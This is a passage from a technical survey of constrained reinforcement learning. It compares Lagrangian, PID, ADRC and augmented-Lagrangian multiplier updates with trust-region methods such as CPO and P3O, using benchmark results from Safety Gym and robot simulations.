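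The size of the violation does not affect that first step. At a measured cost of 500, the plain rule would raise λ to about 16.6, while Adam would still raise it to 0.036. The learning rate therefore sets roughly how far λ moves per update, rather than how much it changes for each unit of excess cost. Adam prevents sudden jumps in the penalty, but it also raises the penalty slowly after a serious violation. Its running average can keep λ rising after the cost has fallen back, which contributes to oscillation.

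Readers of the documentation could easily miss this difference. In OmniSafe's source code, the comment above the multiplier update gives the plain gradient formula, but the code below it passes the gradient to the PyTorch optimiser chosen in the settings, then sets λ to zero if the result is negative.

### One critic or two

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (RCPO; Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) puts the penalty into the reward, so the learner receives r − λc at each step, where c is the cost. A single critic predicts the discounted sum of these penalised rewards, and λ is still updated from the measured constraint. RCPO needs one fewer value network than PPO-Lagrangian and does not change the policy update of PPO or another actor-critic algorithm.

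A single critic's predictions include the penalty, so they become outdated when λ changes. If the robot can expect a return of 10 and a future cost of 4 from some state, the state's penalised value is 9 at λ = 0.25 and 6 at λ = 1. When λ rises from 0.25 to 1, separate critics for return and cost give the new value immediately, as 10 − 4λ, while a single critic keeps predicting 9 until it has learned from enough new data.

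This error depends on how dangerous a state is, so it can distort the choice between actions. Suppose λ has just risen from 0.25 to 1 and the robot escapes from the dangerous state to one with no future cost. The stale critic overvalues the starting state by 3, so the one-step advantage estimate for the escape is 3 too low. For the opposite move, the estimate is about 3 too high. The error therefore favours dangerous moves just after violations have raised λ, when the higher penalty should discourage them. If the estimate uses the full observed return, the remaining error is the same for every action in the state, so it favours none of them. At the common setting of g = 0.95, some of the bias between actions remains.

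Tessler and colleagues deal with this by having the critic learn fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest, so that λ is almost constant while the critic learns. In their robot experiments, λ started at zero with a learning rate of 0.0000005. They prove that, with these different speeds, RCPO converges to a feasible policy, though not necessarily the best one, provided that every policy at a local minimum of the discounted cost is feasible.

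The condition is necessary because the critic learns from discounted costs, while the limit may apply to something else, such as average motor torque over an episode. PPO-Lagrangian has the same mismatch. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost 300 steps away has about 5 per cent of its full weight in the cost critic, but it counts in full towards Ĉ. The multiplier can raise the overall penalty until Ĉ meets the limit, but it carries no information about which early action led to a distant cost.

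Tessler and colleagues tested RCPO with PPO on six simulated robots, each trained for a million steps, with average torque limited to 25 per cent. They compared it with PPO using fixed penalty weights of 0, 0.00001, 0.1 and 100.

| Robot | Best reward with a fixed weight that met the limit | RCPO's torque | RCPO's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 11.7 | 24% | 72.7 |
| Walker2d | 3,364 | 25.2% | 592 |
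| Hopper | 866 | 26% | 1,139 |
| Humanoid | no weight met it | 24.3% | 606 |
| Half-cheetah | −0.4 | 26.7% | 1,547 |
| Ant | 1,012 | 15.2% | 1,032 |

The adaptive penalty kept all six robots close to the limit or under it, which no fixed weight did. But the large gains on Swimmer and half-cheetah may be partly due to the coarse choice of fixed weights. Swimmer broke the limit with a weight of 0.1 and used hardly any torque with a weight of 100, while half-cheetah broke the limit at 0.00001 and lost all its reward at 0.1. Tessler and colleagues tested no weights in between on either robot. RCPO did badly on Walker2d, where ordinary PPO, with a weight of zero, already met the limit and earned more than five times as much reward.

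### The 2019 Safety Gym results

Ray and colleagues ran the experiment that established PPO-Lagrangian as a standard method. They trained five algorithms on all 18 constrained Safety Gym environments, with a limit of 25 and three random seeds (independent training runs) per environment. To average across tasks, they divided each return by unconstrained PPO's return. They measured violation as the excess over 25, divided by unconstrained PPO's excess.

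| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

On a task where unconstrained PPO has a cost of 125, a violation of 0.026 corresponds to an average cost of 27.6, and CPO's 0.593 to about 84. Ray and colleagues concluded that the Lagrangian methods "more-or-less reliably enforce constraints". This surprised them, because CPO recalculates its penalty from scratch at every update and had beaten Lagrangian training in its original paper. They suggested that approximation errors prevented CPO from meeting the limit on these harder tasks.

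Under the ranking rule, CPO's higher return doesn't improve its ranking, because CPO exceeded the limit. But complying with the limit reduced PPO-Lagrangian's return to about a quarter of unconstrained PPO's, and its score fell from 0.354 on the easier environments to 0.126 on those with denser hazards.

Part of that low average comes from Doggo, the four-legged robot. Unconstrained PPO learned to make it walk and earned high returns, but PPO-Lagrangian's normalised return was 0.0 after 100 million steps, and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.054. CPO reached 0.552, with a larger violation than unconstrained PPO. No constrained algorithm learned to walk safely. PPO-Lagrangian's violation on Doggo was only 0.021, but a robot that makes no progress is unlikely to enter hazards, so this is weak evidence of safe behaviour. Over the Point and Car environments alone, PPO-Lagrangian's return averages 0.36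 and its violation 0.029.

TRPO-Lagrangian's higher return is weak evidence that it handles constraints better than PPO-Lagrangian. It earned 0.565 on the Point environments, compared with 0.348 for PPO-Lagrangian, but unconstrained TRPO also earned 1.436 times as much as unconstrained PPO. TRPO-Lagrangian kept 39 per cent of its base algorithm's unconstrained return, and PPO-Lagrangian kept 35 per cent.

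Ray and colleagues tuned each class of algorithm by hand and warn that the results may not show the best each could do. The gap in constraint violation between CPO and the Lagrangian methods is so large that it probably reflects more than tuning, at least for these implementations, but tuning could more easily explain the differences in return.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

PPO-Lagrangian is still a routine baseline for new methods, including those in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025), *SB-TRPO* (2025), *CSPO* (2026) and *PPO-EAL* (2026). The researchers making these comparisons are promoting their own methods, and the set-up can put the baseline at a disadvantage. For instance, the *SB-TRPO* experiments use a cost limit of zero, and because measured cost can't be negative, λ can rise but never fall.

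Spoor and colleagues, who had no rival algorithm to promote, trained PPO-Lagrangian on the eight tasks from their sweep of fixed weights, with two cost limits per task and ten seeds per setting. Its average cost met the limit in 12 of the 16 settings. In the other four, the limit was 25 and the average cost was between 25.35 and 27.75. The fixed weights chosen from the sweep met the limit in 9 of the 16 settings, and their worst miss was a cost of 506 against a limit of 400. The adaptive penalty thus met the limits more accurately and did not require trying 25 weights per task.

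These are averages, and individual runs varied widely. On half-cheetah with a limit of 25, the mean cost was 22.26 with a standard deviation of 15.09, so some finished policies were probably well over the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than they need.

Their results also show that an adaptive penalty can bring cost near its target without finding a good policy at that cost. Every policy with a cost below 25 also satisfies a limit of 400, so relaxing the limit can't reduce the best achievable return. Yet on the Ant velocity task, PPO-Lagrangian's average return fell from 3,387 to 2,727 when the limit rose from 25 to 400, while its cost rose from 28 to 323. On Hopper, the return stayed at about 1,683 while the cost rose from 25 to 358. In both cases the learner used most of the extra allowance without increasing its return.

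The largest recent comparison is in *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs its physics simulation on graphics processors. They trained each method for 500 million steps with ten seeds, on eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, and called a result safe if the average cost was below 25. A method wins on a task at a given level if it has the highest reward among the safe methods. Two of the strongest competing methods were P3O, which increases a penalty coefficient while the policy violates the limit, and FOCOPS, which builds the constraint into the policy update.

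| Method | Safe results (of 24) | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| PPO without a constraint | 3 | 2 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty weight of 1 | 12 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 2 |
| P3O | 17 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 6 |

The comparison with a fixed penalty is the clearest evidence for adapting λ, because both methods build on the same PPO. Each was safe on seven of eight tasks at the easiest level, but at the hardest, the fixed penalty was safe on two and PPO-Lagrangian on all eight. Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15 and 35, and it adjusted its cost to the new limit in every environment.

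PPO-Lagrangian's lead in safety over P3O and FOCOPS is smaller than it looks in the table. Two of FOCOPS's four failures had costs of 25.1, and all seven of P3O's had costs at or below 29. The differences in reward were often much larger. On the middle level of the Point robot's goal task, FOCOPS had a reward of 73.3 at a cost of 24.6, while PPO-Lagrangian had a reward of 16.7 at a cost of 7.3 and used less than a third of its cost allowance.

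P3O's eight wins came with more unsafe behaviour during training. On the easiest level, Tomilin and colleagues measured how far each of four methods exceeded the cost limit over the whole run. P3O had the largest total on every task but one, and on the humanoid velocity task its excess averaged more than the limit itself. For a robot that learns in the real world, PPO-Lagrangian could be the better choice despite its lower reward.

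Tuning accounts for some of the reward gap. Tomilin and colleagues took their PPO settings, including a clipping range of ε = 0.3, from software tuned for unconstrained locomotion. On the easiest box-pushing task, they varied one setting at a time, with three seeds and 300 million steps. Reducing ε to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward from 25.3 to 81.2, with a cost of 24.9. FOCOPS earned 50.3 with its standard settings. Increasing PPO-Lagrangian's entropy bonus from 0.005 to 0.02 raised its reward to 70.1. The multiplier's learning rate mattered less. In a separate sweep over 500 million steps, rates of 3, 10 and 30 gave rewards of 32.1, 39.4 and 23.7, all with costs close to 25.

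FOCOPS also improved with tuning, to 71.2, and P3O reached 82.1 with the smaller ε, though at a cost of 25.9. On this task, the settings of the underlying PPO affected reward more than the choice of constraint method did. That supports using a simple penalty, since tuning PPO may help more than adopting a more complicated way of handling cost. But the sweeps covered only three tasks at the easiest level, and PPO-Lagrangian fell furthest behind on the harder ones.

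## Whether the multiplier can be kept from oscillating

PPO-Lagrangian usually finishes close to its cost limit, but during training the cost often swings above and below it. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel report oscillation or slowly corrected overshoot in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried. Training is unsafe while the cost is above the limit, and a run that stops then produces an unsafe policy.

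The swings arise because λ is a running total of past violations. When the cost first exceeds the limit, the total is still small, so the penalty is weak. λ keeps rising for as long as the cost stays above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost gets back down to the limit. The oversized penalty then pushes the cost well below the limit, and λ falls only as unused allowance accumulates. Control engineers call this kind of update integral control. It makes the multiplier lag the cost by a quarter of a cycle, which Stooke and colleagues found in their training curves.

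### A one-dimensional model

Suppose the whole policy is a single number x, with reward −(x − 2)²/2, cost x and a cost limit of 1. Without the limit, the best choice is x = 2. The Lagrangian is −(x − 2)²/2 − λ(x − 1), and its slope in x is 2 − x − λ. If x follows this slope and λ grows at k times the excess cost, then

dx/dt = 2 − x − λ and dλ/dt = k(x − 1).

Both stop changing only at x = 1 and λ = 1, the correct solution. Writing u for the excess cost x − 1 and combining the two equations gives

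u″ + u′ + ku = 0.

This is the equation for a weight on a spring, with stiffness k and friction 1. Its solutions have the form e^(st), where s = (−1 ± √(1 − 4k))/2. If k is at most 1/4, s is real and the cost approaches the limit without oscillating. If k exceeds 1/4, s is complex and the cost oscillates.

Now let the penalty also respond to the current violation, by setting λ = I + p(x − 1), where I is the old running total. The equation becomes

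u″ + (1 + p)u′ + ku = 0.

The proportional term p adds damping, so oscillation starts only when k exceeds (1 + p)²/4. Increasing p from 0 to 3 raises this threshold from 1/4 to 4.

The table shows how the system behaves when it starts at x = 2 with I = 0. Net excess is the total cost above the limit over time, with any shortfall below the limit counted as negative.

| k | p | Lowest x | Net excess | Time until x stays within 0.1 of the limit |
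|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 45 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7.8 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.6 |

The net excess is always 1/k, because I has to climb from 0 to 1 and only violations can raise it. A slow multiplier (small k) is stable, but it therefore allows a lot of violation before it enforces the limit. With a fast multiplier (k = 4) and no proportional term, λ overshoots to 2.25 and x drops to 0.56, then rises to 1.20, breaking the limit a second time. Adding the proportional term allows a fast multiplier without these swings.

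An augmented Lagrangian adds the same damping by subtracting a quadratic penalty, (c/2)(x − 1)², from the objective. The slope in x gains the term −c(x − 1), which is the proportional term with p = c. If the penalty applies only above the limit, so does the damping. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) establishes this equivalence more generally, for training that takes one gradient step on the policy per multiplier update. The equivalence is only approximate for PPO, which takes many steps between updates of λ. A proportional term stays fixed during those steps, whereas a quadratic penalty on the cost can change with the policy.

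Stooke and colleagues prefer the proportional term because it leaves the Lagrangian unchanged. They also point out that if the cost is nonlinear in the policy's parameters, the quadratic penalty adds another term that can weaken the damping. The cost in the model is linear, so this problem does not appear there.

### What duality theory guarantees

For each λ, the penalised objective (the Lagrangian) has a maximum over all policies. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the lowest of these maxima over all λ equals the best return of any feasible policy. The theorem requires bounded rewards and costs, and at least one policy that meets every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition).

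The proof represents each policy by how often it visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted. Expected return and expected cost are both weighted sums of these frequencies. Any mixture of two policies' frequencies belongs to a third policy. So if a limit of 10 allows a return of 4, and a limit of 30 allows a return of 10, a limit of 20 must allow at least 7. The curve of best return against the limit is therefore concave, and some penalty weight matches its slope at any limit.

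A neural network can represent only some policies, which creates a gap that Paternain and colleagues bound by a multiple of ε/(1 − γ), where ε measures how closely the network can approximate an arbitrary policy. With rewards and costs of at most 1 per step, a relevant multiplier of 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the gap is at most 2, compared with a maximum return of 100. They concede that most networks used in practice are not the universal approximators the theorem assumes, because these networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution.

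The result also depends on having a single model of the environment. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) considers policies that must meet the limit under the worst of several possible models. It gives an example where the duality gap is non-zero, but the gap disappears when there is only one possible model.

To find the right λ, Paternain and colleagues train the policy almost to its optimum for the current λ, take one step in λ, and repeat. Updating the policy and λ together takes less computation, but the classical convergence proofs for such algorithms, like the one for RCPO, require λ to change much more slowly than the policy. In the one-dimensional model, a slow λ corresponds to a small k, which produces a large net excess.

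A grid-world test shows how incomplete policy training affects the duality gap. An agent had to reach a goal with a 99 per cent probability of avoiding an unsafe bridge. When the experimenters computed the best path exactly for each λ, the gap vanished. When they took only one policy-gradient step for each λ, the gap shrank more slowly and would settle only near zero. The agent learned to use the safe bridge in both cases.

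### Why the right λ can still give the wrong policy

These guarantees do not make the latest policy feasible, as the earlier example with two actions showed. If q is the probability of the risky action there, the Lagrangian's slope in q is 1 − λ, so gradient dynamics give

dq/dt = 1 − λ and dλ/dt = k(q − 0.5).

This model has no friction term, so q oscillates around 0.5 indefinitely. Updating λ more slowly only lengthens the cycle. In the first model, friction came from the curvature of the reward, but here reward and cost are both linear in q. The linearity that closes the duality gap can therefore also leave the learner without friction, which a proportional term would supply.

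Calvo-Fullana and colleagues explain why such ties should be common. A constrained decision problem often needs a randomised policy, while an unconstrained one always has a deterministic optimal policy. At the correct λ, the penalised problem is unconstrained, so it has a deterministic optimal policy. The randomised solution to the constrained problem is also optimal there, so at least two policies tie. If only one policy is optimal at the correct λ, the policies do approach the solution.

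In one simulation, ordinary primal-dual training was used for an agent that divides its time between regions. The multiplier λ crossed 1, the point at which the policy should switch behaviour, after about 382,000 rollouts. The policy switched only at about 390,000, because it had to relearn what to do, and λ kept rising in the meantime.

One remedy is to make the multiplier λ an input to the policy, train the policy for many values of λ, and keep updating λ after deployment, so that the policy can switch as soon as λ does. Under certain assumptions, the long-run average then meets every requirement with probability one. In a test where the agent had to spend at least 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time in four regions, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements. But the deployed agent has to keep measuring its constraint costs, and it still alternates between policies that individually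 violate the requirements. Choosing at random among all the policies from training also meets the requirements on average, but storing every network is impractical.

### How entropy smooths the switch

An entropy bonus, which SAC includes by default, offers another way to break the tie. In the two-action example, adding α times the entropy of the choice makes the best probability of the risky action

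q = 1 / (1 + exp((λ − 1)/α)).

| λ | q without entropy | q at α = 0.01 | q at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.73 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 1 | anything from 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.01 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| 1.1 | 0 | 0.00005 | 0.27 |

With α = 0.1, the abrupt switch at λ = 1 becomes gradual, and each λ has exactly one best policy. If the learner finds this policy before each multiplier update, a multiplier near λ = 1 settles when its step size η is below 8α. This limit is 0.8 at α = 0.1 and 0.08 at α = 0.01.

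However, the learner now solves a slightly different problem. At α = 1 and a limit of 0.8, it chooses the risky action only 73 per cent of the time even when λ is zero, so it leaves part of its allowance unused.

*Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) proves last-iterate convergence for two methods, meaning that the current policy itself converges, rather than an average over training. The first method adds entropy to the policy's objective and a quadratic term to the multiplier's, and converges to an optimal constrained policy at a sublinear rate. The second uses optimistic gradients, which extrapolate from recent changes, and converges at a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per step. Neither method needs λ to change much more slowly than the policy. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026)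 continues this work. These theorems do not cover PPO's clipped update with learned critics, so they do not prove that PPO-Lagrangian converges.

### PID control

Stooke and colleagues replaced the usual multiplier update with proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a standard technique in engineering. After each batch, they set

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D D).

Here Δ is the measured cost minus the limit, and I is the running total of Δ, kept at or above zero. D is the rise in cost since the previous batch, or zero if the cost fell. The designer chooses the three gains, K_P, K_I and K_D. With K_P = K_D = 0, the formula reduces to the ordinary Lagrangian method.

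Suppose the limit is 25, I is 100, and the gains are K_P = 0.05, K_I = 0.01 and K_D = 0.1. The cost rises from 30 to 40, so λ = 0.75 + 1.15 + 1 = 2.9. In the next batch the cost falls to 20, so λ = −0.25 + 1.10 + 0 = 0.85. With integral control alone, λ would have been 1.15 and then 1.10, barely changing in response to either shift in cost.

"Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods" tested PID control of the multiplier with PPO on Safety Gym. With the four-legged Doggo robot on a button task, integral control alone (K_I = 0.01) made the cost oscillate at limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, and adding a proportional term (K_P = 1) damped the oscillations. The paper then varied K_I on four tasks, with four runs per setting, and summed the cost above the limit over training. A proportional term reduced this total on every task as long as K_I was below 0.1. On the button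 task, derivative control also removed the initial overshoot and slowed the cost's approach to the limit.

Raising K_I alone made the oscillations smaller as well as faster, and eventually removed them, which seems to contradict the one-dimensional model. The model does reproduce the smaller swings if the disturbance comes from reward learning, for example when the agent discovers a high-reward but risky shortcut. If a settled system suddenly receives an extra upward push of 1 on x, the cost peaks 0.74 above the limit at k = 0.25 but only 0.36 above it at k = 4.

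High integral gain had a different drawback in the experiments. At K_I = 0.1, the penalty jumped between its extremes from batch to batch, which lowered the return. Cost measurements are noisy, and a high gain passes the noise on to the policy. Proportional and derivative terms can also pass on noise, so Stooke and colleagues smoothed the measurements used to compute them.

The right gains also depend on the scale of the rewards, because multiplying all rewards by ten makes the correct λ ten times larger. Balancing the sizes of the reward and cost gradients largely removed this dependence. On the easier Point goal task, the learning curves were then nearly identical with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10.

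### ADRC control

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that PID control is still too sensitive to its gains, and they propose active disturbance rejection control (ADRC) instead.

One method replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the current cost and tightens smoothly. For example, suppose the limit is 25, the tightening rate is 0.1 per update, and the cost starts at 75 and is not changing. The target is then about 45 after 20 updates and 27 after 50. This avoids a sudden large penalty at the start but deliberately allows some early violation.

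The method also adds an observer, a running estimate of everything besides λ that makes the cost speed up or slow down. Zhang and colleagues derive a lower bound for the observer's gain, ω, and estimate this bound during training from how abruptly the measured cost changes. Substituting the observer into the control rule gives a PID formula applied to the gap between the cost and the moving target. The method differs from ordinary PID in its moving target and its automatic choice of ω, which links the three gains.

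Their main experiment used five seeds. These are the PPO results, measured over the whole of training:

| Multiplier update | Car push: violation rate | Car push: average cost | Racecar goal: violation rate | Racecar goal: average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68% | 43.4 | 81% | 54.2 |
| PID | 62% | 33.7 | 72% | 49.0 |
| ADRC | 42% | 29.2 | 47% | 30.1 |

ADRC clearly reduced violations, but PPO still exceeded the limit for over 40 per cent of training. The improvement also depended on the base algorithm. With TD3, an off-policy algorithm related to SAC, the violation rate fell from 81 per cent under gradient updates to 41 per cent under ADRC on the push task, but only from 75 to 71 per cent on the racecar task.

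In an ablation on the racecar task, PPO with full ADRC had a violation rate of 33 per cent. The rate rose to 65 per cent without the moving target and to 54 per cent without the observer, so both parts seem to help reduce violations. With PID, the rate was 79 per cent.

The claim that ADRC is insensitive to its settings is weaker. Changing one control gain from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20 to 70 per cent, though even the worst setting beat the PID baseline. The lowest rate came with an average cost of only 15.4, and a learner can reduce violations simply by staying further below the limit than necessary. On a swimming task, replacing PID with ADRC cut PPO's final violation rate from 28 to 14 per cent and lowered the average reward from 30.1 to 29.4. That is a good trade if the limit must hold in most episodes, but the lower average cost does not count as an improvement under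 the CMDP objective.

### Augmented Lagrangians for PPO

*PPO-EAL* adds the quadratic penalty to PPO. Its objective is

R(π) − λ(C(π) − d) − (β/2)max(0, C(π) − d)²,

with one multiplier and one quadratic term per constraint. A quadratic penalty without a multiplier generally meets the limit exactly only as its weight goes to infinity, which makes training unstable. The developers argue that with a multiplier close to its correct value, a finite β is enough. Unlike APPO, an earlier augmented-Lagrangian version of PPO, their method updates λ only between batches rather than during the passes over a batch.

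The theory supports the practical algorithm less than it appears to. The exactness theorem requires a sufficiently large β, but in the experiments β equals the multiplier's small learning rate. With β 50 or 100 times larger, the robot in a walking task broke one of its limits. The convergence proof also assumes that the only possible long-run behaviours are stationary solutions, which excludes permanent oscillation from the start.

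The policy-update formula also differs from the objective. It squares the clipped cost-advantage term without adding the current excess over the limit. If the advantages average zero, this penalty is zero at the start of each update, even for a policy far above the limit. During the update, it discourages changes that raise the cost but does not directly penalize violation.

A second version adds what the developers call momentum. At each update, λ also changes by a constant times the change in cost since the previous iteration. These changes add up to a constant times the current cost, so momentum is equivalent to a proportional term except when λ reaches zero.

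Their simulations limited how often a robot could exceed thresholds for speed, position or torque. By their criteria, PPO-Lagrangian met the requirements on all four tasks. Average rewards at the end of training were:

| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-EAL | PPO-EAL with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 597.4 | 597.2 | 597.7 |
| Cart and double pendulum | 575.3 | 576.3 | 577.3 |
| Robot arm reaching | 18.7 | 35.4 | 33.7 |
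| Four-legged walking | 27.1 | 27.5 | 27.6 |

The gain is large only on the robot arm. There, the version without momentum slightly exceeded a velocity limit, while APPO scored 33.8 and met both limits. On the walking task, APPO broke two of the three limits.

The walking results in the table come from one random seed. It was the only one of five seeds to meet all the limits outright without momentum, and two seeds met them with momentum. The developers counted one more seed in each version as borderline. Momentum halved the average rate of torque violations from 0.0084 to 0.0042 per cent, below the limit of 0.005 per cent. Most of the evidence for greater stability thus favours the proportional term rather than the quadratic one.

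The developers also tried the method on a real robot fitting a gear onto a shaft. In 20 trials, PPO-EAL succeeded 80 per cent of the time and unconstrained PPO 30 per cent. In successful trials, the average peak force was 53.4 newtons with PPO, 28.7 with PPO-EAL and 21.5 with momentum added. All three averages were above the 15-newton threshold, which the constraint allowed the robot to exceed in a small fraction of time steps. The trials did not include PPO-Lagrangian, so they show the value of constraining force, but not of the augmented Lagrangian in particular.

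### A comparison without a favoured method

Spoor and colleagues also tested PID control in the 16 settings where they compared fixed weights with PPO-Lagrangian's gradient updates. The whole study included 2,480 PPO runs. A win again means the highest return among the methods that met the limit.

| Multiplier | Limits met (of 16) | Wins (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, chosen from the sweep | 9 | 2 |
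| Gradient update | 12 | 7 |
| PID update | 9 | 6 |

No method met the limit in the remaining setting, the Point goal task with a limit of 25. The best method often changed with the limit as well as the task. PID control was the best method on three of the four navigation tasks at a limit of 25 and on none of them at a limit of 10.

The contrast is largest on the Point goal task with a cost limit of 10. Gradient updates gave a return of 6.62 at a cost of 9.06, while PID control gave a return of 22.34 at a cost of 27.47. PID control got its higher return by exceeding the limit. It had not found a better trade-off, since a fixed weight chosen for a limit of 25 earned a higher return (23.80) at a lower cost (25.48).

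The 2,480-run study by Spoor and colleagues is evidence against treating PID control as an automatic improvement, but it is a weak test of damping. It tried only one PID setting, with K_P = K_I = 0.0001 and no derivative term. With equal gains, the proportional term adds only as much to the multiplier as one batch of accumulated violation. In the examples from Stooke and colleagues with K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.01, it adds as much as 100 batches. The PID runs in Spoor's study therefore used almost pure integral control.

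The integral term was also slow. With the cost 17.5 above the limit, it raised λ by 0.00175 per update, or about 3 over the full run of 1,750 updates. The gradient method, with a learning rate of 0.035, would move λ about 20 times as fast using Adam and about 350 times as fast using plain gradient steps. On the Point goal task, PID control gave a cost of 27.47 at a limit of 10 and 30.84 at a limit of 25, which suggests that λ had not moved far enough for the choice of limit to make much difference. The same gains move λ much faster on velocity tasks, where violations can be in the hundreds.

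The published averages cover only the last 5 per cent of training, so they do not measure how much unsafe behaviour PID control prevented earlier. PID control also did not always make final results more consistent across seeds. On half-cheetah with a cost limit of 25, its average cost was 16.76 with a standard deviation of 28.28, nearly double the standard deviation under gradient updates.

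## The case for building the constraint into the policy update

An adaptive penalty rises only after the policy has violated the constraint. The alternative is to predict each candidate policy's cost before adopting it, and to choose only among policies whose predicted cost is within the limit. The constraint then applies from the first update, without waiting for a multiplier to adjust.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

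Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, turned this idea into an algorithm, CPO, by adding a cost limit to TRPO. A batch collected by the old policy also gives an estimate of what a slightly different policy would cost:

C(π_new) ≈ C(π_old) + (average cost advantage of π_new's actions) / (1 − γ).

The formula would be exact if it averaged over the states the new policy visits. The batch contains only states the old policy visited, so the prediction is reliable only for policies close to the old one. CPO therefore maximises the predicted return while keeping the predicted cost at or below d and the KL divergence from the old policy at or below a small number K.

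Solving this exactly for a neural network is too expensive, so CPO replaces return and cost by straight-line approximations and the KL divergence by a quadratic one. Let Δ be the change in the network's weights, g and b the gradients of return and cost, and H the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence. The problem becomes

maximise g·Δ subject to C(π_old) − d + b·Δ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ K.

The best step points along H⁻¹(g − λb). This λ is again a Lagrange multiplier, but CPO computes it from scratch for every batch.

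Suppose a policy has two weights, x and y. Raising either by 1 raises the return by 1. Raising x by 1 also raises the cost by 1, but changing y does not affect the cost. If H is the identity matrix and K = 0.02, no step can be longer than 0.2.

| Cost minus limit before the step | Step in (x, y) | λ | Predicted change in return | Cost minus limit after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (0.14, 0.14) | 0 | +0.28 | −0.36 |
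| 0 | (0, 0.20) | 1 | +0.20 | 0 |
| 0.1 | (−0.10, 0.17) | 1.58 | +0.07 | 0 |
| 0.3 | (−0.20, 0) | none | −0.20 | 0.1 |

At the cost limit, CPO stops raising x and puts the whole step into y. In the last row, the cost exceeds its limit by 0.3, and no permitted step can remove that excess, so CPO takes a recovery step, which ignores reward and lowers the cost as fast as the KL limit allows. A line search then shortens either kind of step if the batch estimates show that it would break a limit.

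*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) proposes PCPO, a variant that takes an ordinary TRPO step and then moves to the nearest policy that satisfies the approximate cost limit. This method always produces an update. In the last row, it would move to (−0.30, 0.14), which removes the whole excess but makes the step longer than the original limit allows. At the boundary, it would move to (0, 0.14) and gain less return than CPO.

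### What the bound promises

CPO comes with a worst-case guarantee. If the algorithm solved each update exactly, the new policy's cost would satisfy

C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2K) γa / (1 − γ)²,

where a is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. With K = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and a = 0.1, the permitted excess is 140. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so the bound rules out nothing. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that keeps every policy feasible if the first one is, but its steps could be very small at discount factors close to 1.

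In practice, CPO does not solve the update exactly either. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, list three sources of error: the batch is a random sample, the linear and quadratic approximations are inexact, and CPO only approximates H⁻¹, because inverting H, which has one row per network weight, would take too much computation. These errors can produce policies that violate the constraints, and CPO must then recover from them.

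In the 2017 experiments, simulated robots ran in a circle while staying inside a narrower safe zone, or collected apples while avoiding bombs. CPO held the cost close to its limit. A learned multiplier with the same trust-region updates often corrected too much or too little. On the circle task with a four-legged robot, this method kept the cost roughly within the limit until about iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and the cost spiked. With a simpler robot, starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations but substantially reduced the return.

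These runs illustrate the delay that CPO is meant to remove. On most tasks, Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin by including in the cost a learned estimate of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state. Without that margin, CPO came close to satisfying the true limit, but on Safety Gym in 2019 its cost finished far above the limit.

### Penalties inside PPO's loss

P3O keeps PPO's clipped objective and avoids H altogether. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, maximise

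L_R − κ max(0, L_C),

where L_R is PPO's usual objective, κ is a fixed or slowly rising weight, and L_C is the average of

max(ρA_c, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A_c) + (1 − γ)(C(π_old) − d).

The outer maximum, a ReLU, switches the penalty off when the predicted cost is within the limit. The inner maximum replaces PPO's minimum because the objective is to reduce cost. It treats a cost advantage of 2 the way PPO's objective treats a reward advantage of −2. If an action with that cost advantage has become more likely, the maximum keeps the gradient that lowers its probability, whereas a minimum would remove that gradient once the ratio exceeded 1 + ε.

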